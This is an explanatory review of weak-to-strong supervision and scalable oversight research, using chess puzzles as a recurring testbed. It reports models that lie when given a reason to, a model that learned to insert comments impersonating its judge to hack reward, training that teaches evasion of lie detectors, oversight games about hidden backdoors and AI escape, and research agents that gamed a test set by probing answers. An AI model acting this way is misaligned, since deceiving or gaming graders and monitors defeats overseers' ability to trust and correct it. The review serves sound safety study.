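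People who supervise an AI system may lack evidence they need. Suppose an AI agent writes reports about its own work. The supervisor reads only the reports and labels a case harmful if the report mentions harm, while the student also sees a full log of the agent's actions. In 90 of 100 cases the report is accurate, and in the other 10 it omits a harm recorded in the log. A student that learns "the report mentions harm" matches all 100 labels, while one that learns "harm occurred" matches only 90. Training therefore favours the wrong rule, even though the student has the evidence for the right one. The student can simulate the supervisor's error, and a more intelligent supervisor who read only the reports would make the same error.

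### Honesty as a hidden fact

A model's report is honest if it matches what the model believes and truthful if it matches the facts, so its honesty depends on something inside the model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difference with a football referee who wrongly believes that somebody has bribed the linesman. He ignores a correct signal and makes a call that is honest but untrue.

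An answer key made of facts can rank a lying model above an honest one. In a hypothetical example, one model believes the right answer to 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and always reports its belief, so it scores 80%. A second model believes the right answer to 95% but lies on a random tenth of the questions. It scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, which is 6 points higher. The second term counts the questions where it lies about a mistaken belief and so gives the right answer.

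Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They asked each model about a checkable fact three times in neutral terms, added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no, and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They also put the same fact into a prompt that gave the model a reason to lie, and counted the reply as a lie if it contradicted that belief.

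The share of lies ranged from 26.6% to 63.0% among ten well-known models of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A weak-to-strong experiment on science questions measures accuracy, so a student could recover most of the accuracy gap and still lie whenever a prompt included a reason to.

The benchmark works only if a model answers neutral questions sincerely. It would count a model as honest if the model told the same lie with and without pressure. Ren and colleagues also tested only facts that people can verify, so the benchmark doesn't cover the case that worries alignment researchers most, in which only the model knows the answer.

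A supervisor who has to rely on a student's own answers would struggle to tell a student that reports what it believes from one that reports what the supervisor would accept. The two give the same answers wherever the supervisor is right, and where the supervisor is wrong, training on the supervisor's labels favours the second student. Asking more questions doesn't help, because all the answers come from the model whose honesty is in doubt. Burns and colleagues describe honesty as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, the theoretical problem of how to get at what a superhuman model knows even under worst-case assumptions. Chess has no counterpart to this problem, since a supervisor can judge a move without knowing whether the player believes in it.

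### What the judge can see

Research on scalable oversight, which aims to help weak supervisors judge stronger systems, has tested how much hidden evidence matters. Much of this research studies debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

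*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that contained the answer, but the judge could not. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the debaters and the judge saw the same material.

When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than when it answered alone. Judges did better still when they read the article themselves, so the debates passed on only part of the evidence. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all. Of the two judges the researchers considered most informative on text questions, one improved slightly and the other showed no significant change. Much of the benefit when the article was hidden therefore probably came from giving the judge evidence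 it lacked.

Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that, in consultancies with human judges, the consultant caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. Training a model on such verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes.

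More recent work shows that debate can also help when the judge sees everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles with exact answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In one pairing, the judge alone could solve 12.5% of the puzzles and the stronger model 62.5%.

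Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic claimed. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A supervisor can fail because it lacks evidence or because it lacks skill. A chess puzzle tests only for lack of skill, while a question about a model's honesty can involve both.

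Human judges may also respond differently from the models used in their place. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and gave the debaters no text that was hidden from the judges. They recruited 507 people and balanced the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after consultancy. Since guessing would score 50%, debate mostly undid the effect of the false beliefs.

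The model judges started far higher. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. A small model can stand in for a person who calculates badly, but it is less clear that it can stand in for someone who starts with the wrong idea and lacks the background to check it.

### Students that try to mislead

In a full game of chess, an opponent can set traps but cannot hide a piece, and a puzzle has no opponent. Most weak-to-strong experiments also assume that the strong model is cooperative. Ansh recommends a separate test for scheming models, in which one team alters copies of the strong model to undermine a supervision method and a second team has to show that the method still works. He thinks this may be too harsh on some weak-to-strong methods, particularly those that examine a model's internals, because the first team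 would have more control over those internals than a real schemer probably would.

A cooperative test can't reliably reveal a schemer, because the model may recognise the domain and behave well there. Chess puzzles are especially easy to recognise, so a high score would show the student's ability at chess but not what it would do on a task where nobody can check the answer.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured oversight in games with an opponent. One model, the "Guard", tries to supervise, and a usually stronger one, the "Houdini", tries to defeat it. The researchers played many pairs of models against each other and gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as chess organisations do for players. If G is the Guard's rating and H the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

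1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' replies. They tried this on a counting game with a known winning strategy before turning to oversight. Skill at the game rose with general ability until the models found the strategy, then levelled off. In such a game, a weak supervisor that knows the winning strategy cannot fall behind, however capable its opponent becomes, but a supervisor of open-ended work has no such guarantee.

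The four oversight games gave very different results. The success rates below are estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side of an argument | 51.7% | Helps the judge, but not the debaters |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret enemy among the players | 13.5% | Helps both sides, the villagers more |
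| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% | Helps the attacker much more |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Helps the monitor, but hardly the AI |

The highest success rate is more than five times the lowest, but raw success rates do not show which game is easiest to supervise. A debate judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other three games. The 51.7% rate in debate is therefore barely better than guessing, and the 13.5% rate in Mafia may be more impressive.

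The last column matters more for whether results carry over. As models improve, supervision gets easier in debate and harder in Backdoor Code, so a researcher who studied only one of them would expect the wrong trend in the other. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers mainly wrote more backdoors that worked, and the working ones were no better hidden, so the trend there is less alarming than it looks.

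These rates come from lines fitted to the game results, and they assume the best possible chain of supervision, in which each model helps to oversee a somewhat stronger one. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and instructed deception may differ from deception that a model learns in training. The exact percentages could easily change with newer models, but the rates differ so much between games that any single game is a poor guide to the others.

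Results can vary just as much within one game. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about four stories. Their accuracy was 72% on a story about a missing quarterback and 29% on one about a missing briefcase. Someone who tested only the first story would have thought the method worked well.

### New inputs and new standards

A supervisor's labels can become unreliable because the inputs change or because the standard for a correct label changes. A chess student trained on middlegames may do badly on endgames, but the rules still determine the correct evaluation of every endgame position. An engine can label a few thousand of these positions, and researchers can measure how much accuracy the student loses.

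Reward models face the same kind of shift when developers use them for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can predict preferences well on the original prompts and replies, but training leads the assistant to produce different kinds of replies. The reward model's earlier accuracy does not guarantee that it will judge the new replies well. Even if people's standard for a good reply has not changed, someone has to collect new judgements to find out whether the reward model still follows it.

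Sometimes the standard changes. If doctors learn that a common dose of a medicine is dangerous, a reply recommending that dose becomes harmful, and the old training and test labels for it are wrong. A student could then have a PGR near 1 when measured against the outdated standard. The student's pretraining text would also mostly recommend the old dose, so weak labels would have to override what the student learned in pretraining rather than elicit it.

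The rules of a game can also change. If stalemate became a win instead of a draw, researchers could adapt a chess engine to the new rule and use it to relabel every puzzle. When views of harm change, there is no equivalent program, so people have to reconsider the cases, including some that the new standard does not clearly cover. An ordinary weak-to-strong experiment on chess leaves out this work. Changing a rule halfway through would add the relabeling but not the harder task of judging unclear cases.

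### Training against a learned grader

Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervision could eventually produce superhuman reward models or safety classifiers, which developers would then use to align other models. They test the student on fixed items such as chess puzzles, whereas a model trained against a reward model adapts to the reward model's weaknesses, because it earns reward for any reply the reward model overrates.

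Suppose a grader makes no mistakes except that it approves any reply claiming that an expert has already checked it. If 10 of 1,000 test replies are wrong and make this claim, the grader is 99% accurate on the test. But a model trained to get its approval could learn to make the claim every time. The grader would then approve every reply, and its 99% test accuracy would not measure how well it judges the model's replies.

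In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They kept the judge fixed and used the correct answers only to monitor training. Reward kept rising, but the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the trained model's accuracy rose and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them.

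On held-out problems, the judge could solve 66.7%, the model trained for the judge's approval peaked at 72.6%, and a model trained on correct answers peaked at 77.3%. At its peak, the approval-trained model had recovered 5.9 of the 10.6 points between the judge and the model trained on correct answers, a PGR of 0.56. A respectable PGR can thus come just before accuracy declines, and without an answer key a developer would not know when to stop training.

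Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised the peak to 74.7%, for a PGR of 0.76, and largely prevented the later decline. Kenton and colleagues report a recovery of 45% because they measure from the peak of the model trained without a critic. The critic needed a word limit because in early tests it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues also warn that debate may work less well on tasks without checkable answers, where a judge may find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

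The same pattern appears with other graders. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical questions against a list of marking criteria and checked them on an independent medical benchmark. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then fell while the training score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator approve wrong solutions, and its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept increasing. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the grader on new human feedback can slow the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

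Imperfect graders don't always lead to decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same amount to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks replies perfectly, so picking the reply with the highest score does no harm. Whether a grader does harm depends on whether it overrates the kinds of reply that training can easily produce more of. A PGR doesn't measure this, because it counts mistakes without regard to how easily a model could exploit them.

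The obvious grader for honesty is a lie detector that reads the model's internal activations. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with one can make a model honest or teach it to evade detection. In one example the researchers examined closely, the detector responded mostly to whether a reply was true but partly to incidental features, which they could exploit with a handwritten reply.

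A grader that is more accurate on fixed items can be worse to train a model against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared graders for creative writing that reasoned before giving a verdict with graders that did not. The reasoning graders were more accurate on fixed validation items at every size tested, but training against the non-reasoning graders often gave better results. Creative writing has no answer key, so quality was measured by another evaluator, and the reversal partly depends on that evaluator's taste.

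## Methods chosen where answers are known and used where they are not

Researchers develop weak-to-strong methods on tasks with an answer key, comparing several and keeping the one with the highest PGR. To be useful for alignment, that method has to work on tasks without an answer key, where PGR can't be measured, such as judging whether a complicated plan would hurt somebody.

The winning method's PGR usually overstates how well it does, even on the task the researchers tested. Suppose a researcher compares 20 methods that would each recover 30% of the gap on a very large test. The real test is smaller, so random error typically moves each PGR up or down by about 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will score about 39% on average by luck, and it would score about 30% on new questions. New questions from the same task won't show whether the method works on other tasks, so researchers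 have to test it on those too.

Burns and colleagues checked their student models against correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets, and tuned the settings only on smaller models and eight datasets. The held-out datasets were still language questions with two possible answers, so they couldn't be used to predict how a method would do on chess or reward modelling. Three methods produced large gains, each in a different setting.

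### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping replaces one large jump from supervisor to student with several small ones. A small model labels examples for a somewhat larger model, which labels new examples for a still larger one, and so on up to the strong student. This is an old idea in alignment. People would first align a model slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align the next.

Burns and colleagues placed two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student on chess, using a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where plain fine-tuning had levelled off. This is probably because PGR on chess was high over small gaps and low over large ones. Hypothetically, if the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and the largest model could solve 80%, a single jump with a PGR of 0.1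 brings the student to 26%. If two intermediate models have ceilings of 40% and 60%, and each step has a PGR of 0.4, the three successive students solve 28%, 41% and 56%.

In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues think smaller steps helped less in these settings because PGR did not fall as the gap widened. They knew this only from measuring PGR at many gap sizes, which requires knowing the correct answers. Without those answers, someone working on questions about honesty could not tell in advance whether the task behaved like chess or like reward modelling.

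Uzunoğlu and colleagues later tried a similar chain on chess, using Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. With plain training at each step, the largest model solved 39.1% of the puzzles, compared with 38.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. Direct supervision had already brought the largest model within two percentage points of the ceiling, so the chain had little room to improve the result.

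### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning penalises the student for departing from the supervisor's label, even when the student is right. The confidence loss adds a term that pulls the student towards its own answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

For a yes-or-no question x, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, the standard training penalty, which is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's answer rounded to 1 (yes) if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 (no) otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

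Adding the two penalties has the same effect as training on a single target, (1 − α)f_w(x) + αf̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and t is 0.5. Plain training, where α is 0, pulls the student towards 0.3, a no. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student keeps its answer. Burns and colleagues used 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, which probably lets the student learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions count for much.

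With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student almost reached the ceiling. Smaller students did slightly worse than they did with plain fine-tuning.

The loss strengthens the student's confidence in its own answer whether or not that answer is right. If the correct answer in the example were no, the student would ignore useful information from its supervisor. The method therefore helps when the student is right more often than the supervisor in cases where they disagree. The language results suggest that this was true of the largest students, but a developer can't check whether it is true for questions about harm without knowing the correct answers.

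The threshold t also causes difficulty when one answer is much more common than the other. In each batch of training examples, the researchers set t so that exactly half of the student's answers counted as yes. This matched their data, because they had used the correct answers to make the two classes about equal in size. If 2% of an AI agent's actions were harmful, the rule would still count 16 actions in a batch of 32 as harmful, when usually one or none would be.

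For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the share of each class from the supervisor's predictions. But if 2% of actions are harmful, a supervisor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 6.5% of all actions, more than three times the true share. It is uncertain how much this error matters. The balancing rule made little difference on most of their datasets but a large difference on a few, and simpler confidence losses did badly when the classes were very unequal.

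In chess, the model writes a move, which can't be rounded to yes or no. Burns and colleagues suggest that a variant of the confidence loss might suit tasks where the model writes its answer. This variant multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities to form the target. In early tests, it beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss.

### Generative fine-tuning

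Before giving the student any weak labels for reward modelling, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which reply people had preferred. They wanted to make the qualities of a reply more salient to the model. In earlier research, a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews had similarly come to represent whether a review was positive.

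Performance gap recovered (PGR) rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training. A team that chose its method from chess results alone would have used bootstrapping for reward modelling, where it gave no improvement.

Generative fine-tuning needs no preference labels, so it is attractive for tasks where good labels are scarce. However, some of the replies in the training text came from people or stronger models, and a student could learn from them what a good reply looks like. A superhuman model would not get this help. Burns and colleagues suggest removing the advantage by collecting replies only from weaker models. They think the method could also help in other settings, but they tested it only on reward modelling.

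### Knowing when to stop

Researchers who have the correct answers can also use them to decide when to stop training. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, stopping when the model scored best against the correct answers raised PGR by 5 to 15 points, depending on the task and the comparison.

Researchers can't use test scores to choose a method when the answers are unknown. Even where the answers are known, the figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy test scores is often high partly by chance.

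The confidence loss made students less dependent on using correct answers to decide when to stop training. For large gaps between supervisor and student on the language tasks, stopping by the correct answers instead of the weak labels added about 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Researchers could report this difference for every new method, since a method that gains little from stopping by the correct answers should lose less on tasks where those answers are unavailable.

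### Trust functions

Researchers can also keep the training unchanged and discard labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident in. On both language tasks and chess, this helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small neural network to filter the weak supervisor's labels. The supervisor first answers questions with known answers. For each one, the researchers save the supervisor's hidden state, the list of numbers its last layer produces at the final token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. The network learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is correct. The supervisor then labels the new questions, the network scores each label between 0 and 1, and the student trains on the highest-scoring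 labels. This can work because the hidden state may contain signs of a mistake even when the answer looks confident.

The table gives the students' accuracies in percent and the PGR calculated for the filtered students.

| Task and models | Plain training | With trust filtering | Strong ceiling | PGR with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 0.99 |
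| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 0.92 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 0.50 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 1.13 |

Filtering brought every student close to its ceiling except in chess with the OLMo2 models, where half of the gap remained. In the last row the student beat the ceiling, which is possible because the ceiling model trained on the same number of correctly labelled puzzles, but the filter didn't choose them. When the researchers kept the filter's puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with those in the answer key, the student still solved 43.6%, so most of its advantage came from which puzzles it trained on.

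Chess makes such strict selection possible. About 95% of the labels the filter kept were correct, although the Qwen3 supervisor solved only 6.9% of puzzles in testing. The student trained on 50,000 puzzles, so about 47,500 of its labels were correct. At the supervisor's accuracy, getting that many correct labels takes a pool of nearly 700,000 puzzles. A program can label that many puzzles, but a group of people could not judge that many examples for harm.

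The filter also helped bootstrapping more than plain training did. With a new filter at each step of the chain, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model's filtered labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the chain only on chess, because Lichess has enough puzzles to train new filters and students repeatedly.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used correct answers elsewhere in the experiments. For the knowledge questions, they set the number of labels to keep by counting how many the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. On chess, they tried several ways of sampling a move from each model and reported the best accuracy. They never used the correct answers to choose individual labels for a student. They say a developer could set the number to keep from a small labelled sample.

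They also describe how to choose a cutoff score from such a sample. Suppose someone checks n of the labels above a cutoff fixed in advance and finds that a share r is wrong. Except with probability δ, the true share of wrong labels above the cutoff is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If 5% of the checked labels are wrong, a developer needs to check about 600 labels to be 95% sure that the true error rate is at most 10%. A chess engine can check 600 moves quickly. To check judgements of harm, the developer would need people whose verdicts are more reliable than the supervisor's, and no such people exist for questions beyond human judgement.

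### Moving a trust function to another task

The filter transferred well to new questions in the same format. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. With the Qwen3 supervisor, the filter's average AUROC was 0.92. When they trained a filter on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. Both the format and the subject changed in that test, so it can't show which mattered more.

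The scores behind the 0.92 average also vary widely. The filter was almost perfect on three science benchmarks, which is a reason to check whether any of their questions also appear in the MMLU training data. It scored 0.85 on SciQ, another science benchmark, and 0.76 on Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations. With the OLMo2 supervisor, it scored only 0.69 on Social IQa. Of the five benchmarks, Social IQa is the closest to a judgement about harm, and the filter did worst on it with both supervisors.

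The mathematics results are more encouraging. For the Qwen3 models, the researchers trained the filter on one set of problems and applied it to a harder set, where its AUROC was 0.83 and 69% of the labels it kept were correct. A developer could try the same with honesty by training a filter on cases people can check and applying it to harder cases in the same format.

That plan assumes that the supervisor's activations differ between its right and wrong answers on the harder cases. This is plausible when a small model makes a calculation error. It is less certain when confident prose has misled the supervisor, because its activations may look the same as when it is right. Training a filter on human supervisors would also require a substitute for hidden states, which are not available for people.

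### Letting AI agents search for the method

Wen and colleagues used nine Claude agents to search for ways to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on labels from a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion. The Qwen models had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

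Searching on preferences made sense even though mathematics and code have more exact answers, because the agents found ways to get those answers without the supervisor. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On coding, they wrote tests and ran the programs. No program can work out which reply a person preferred, so the chat data was harder to cheat on. The exact rules that make games easy to score also make them easy to exploit, since an agent searching for methods on chess could presumably run an engine to get the answers.

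The chat result has weaknesses too, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In one extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether PGR rose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, data used to make choices during development. The 0.97 figure therefore probably overstates how well the best method would do on new chat data.

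When the researchers moved two of the methods to mathematics and coding, they could adjust the settings for the new task but could not add or remove components. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it had about twice the PGR of the best human-tuned method. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave without training, which were much poorer for code.

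Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people found helpful. This method estimates the probability that each label is right. It asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and then combines the result with an estimate of the supervisor's reliability. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B and is right 60% of the time on such pairs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

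(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

so the method sides with A. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then uses the student's own predictions to revise them.

On Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. The researchers attribute this to the first step, where the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. In the example, if the strong model gave A only a 52% chance, the combined probability would be 0.42 and the supervisor's choice would stand. They asked the model only for a one-token choice between the replies, and they suspect that a better way of questioning it would have helped.

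Anthropic's announcement says the team tried the agents' most effective method in this trial, but Wen and colleagues report that the method they tried had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the best method, which may not have been tested at production scale.

Anthropic says the team, which included Leike, chose this problem for its clear score and because a training method that worked across many domains could teach the agents themselves to evaluate fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. So far, the evidence for such a general method comes mainly from one that did well on chat and mathematics and less well on coding, and all three kinds of task have answer keys.

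In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up in which automated researchers looked for ways to train models out of failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it also made models safer in Petri, an audit of their behaviour in multi-turn conversations. These targets are much closer to alignment than chat preferences. But the reported gains are scores on benchmarks and audits, and any deception they fail to detect would not lower the scores.

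## Training on checkable tasks to improve on uncheckable ones

Developers who train a model on checkable tasks and then use it on uncheckable ones rely on it to generalize, and generalization can fail even within a single game.

### From easy puzzles to hard ones

When people can correctly answer only the easier questions in a field, they can train a model on those and hope it improves on the harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. The training labels contain no mistakes, so a weak supervisor's errors can't explain a failure.

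In experiments by Burns and colleagues, fine-tuning on easy chess puzzles raised the models' average score but left them no better, or slightly worse, on puzzles rated 2000 or more. An average can easily hide a loss on hard puzzles. In a hypothetical test of 900 easier puzzles and 100 hard ones, fine-tuning might raise a model's score from 40% to 60% on the easier puzzles and lower it from 20% to 18% on the hard ones. The overall score would still rise from 38% to about 56%. Researchers can find this loss in chess by scoring the hard puzzles separately, but where nobody knows the answers to the hard questions, they could score only the easy ones and would see an improvement.

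The ratings are an imperfect guide to difficulty. They reflect how people do on a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, while the models had to write only the first move. A puzzle that is hard for people may also be easy for a model. These mismatches make the split between easy and hard puzzles less accurate, but they don't obviously explain why the gains shrank as ratings rose.

Results on language tasks were more encouraging. Burns and colleagues rated a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, then trained models on questions below various difficulty cutoffs, using the same number of examples each time. Adding harder questions generally helped, but large models trained only on easy ones often did well. In a preliminary test, they had GPT-4 rank the questions by difficulty instead, and the results were better. They warn that errors in GPT-4's ranking may have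 made these results look better than they should.

Two studies from 2024 found that training on easy problems can help with harder ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues used questions ranging from primary-school science to college-level subjects. Models trained on the easy questions often did about as well on the hard ones as models trained on hard questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues trained an evaluator on the easier levels of a set of mathematics problems and used it to score attempts at the harder levels, which improved results on them.

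Training on easy examples may generalize less well to hard ones in chess because hard puzzles require longer calculations, which easy puzzles give the model little reason to practise. A college-level science question often depends on a fact the model saw in pretraining, so easy questions need only teach it how to answer. If that is right, chess results underestimate easy-to-hard generalization on questions of knowledge, but may be a fair guide to how well models learn to judge long and complicated plans.

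Training on hard puzzles as well as easy ones changes how models play the hard ones. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, with up to a billion parameters, on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles of every difficulty. A model earned a reward only if it played the whole solution correctly. On easy puzzles, this training mainly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the models to play correct moves they had almost never played before, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The models still rarely solved puzzles in the hardest of the five bands.

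Those models were limited to chess and far smaller than the ones Burns and colleagues used, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that models need feedback on hard cases to get better at them, and that feedback isn't available on uncheckable tasks.

### From games to mathematics, code and chat

Several groups have trained language models on games or puzzles and then tested them on other tasks. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had models play against copies of themselves at noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on four kinds of logic puzzle, and *ChessArena* (2025) trained one on chess. The scores in the table are percentages.

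| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, pretrained only | Three games | Average of eight tests, mostly mathematics | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, already an assistant | Three games | The same eight tests | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason | Three games | The same eight tests | 60.4 | 61.8 |
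| Maniparambil and colleagues | OLMo3 7B, already an assistant | Logic puzzles | Olympiad mathematics, 32 attempts | 16.0 | 36.0 |
| *ChessArena* | Qwen3-8B | Chess | ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles | 25.9 | 48 |

The first three rows suggest that games help most when a model has had little other training. Much of the gain may come from learning to work through a problem step by step, which the other two models had presumably learned already. A gain on a Qwen model also needs a control, because uninformative rewards can raise its mathematics scores. When Liu and colleagues had the model play against an opponent that moved at random, training collapsed, so uninformative rewards are less likely to explain the gain here.

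They also had GPT-4.1 look for reasoning habits in the models' games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values, which is useful in poker, in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

The 20-point gain in the fourth row came in stages. The model first imitated puzzle solutions written by a stronger DeepSeek model, which raised its score on the 100 mathematics problems from 16% to 23%. Reinforcement learning on puzzles then raised it to 29%, or to 36% with a bonus for unusual correct solutions. The model had already learned mathematics in earlier training, and Maniparambil and colleagues think the puzzles taught it to search that knowledge better and check its work.

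A problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. With a single attempt, the bonus helped only modestly. Making 32 attempts is useful in mathematics, where a program can pick out the correct one. If a model gives 32 opinions on whether a plan will hurt somebody, a correct one among them helps only if the user can recognize it.

On the mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning also made the model put forward tentative ideas 70% less often than before and abandon a line of reasoning 80% less often. The bonus largely restored these habits. Research on open questions presumably needs them more than puzzles do, so losing them might hurt performance more outside the training tasks than within them.

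The chess result in the last row is a transfer between two domains fully defined by their rules. The gains were uneven, with scores on medium-sized logic puzzles rising from 12.1% to 55.4% while the largest puzzles stayed almost unsolved. Imitating chess solutions sometimes lowered scores on coding tests, so training on one checkable task can hurt performance on another.

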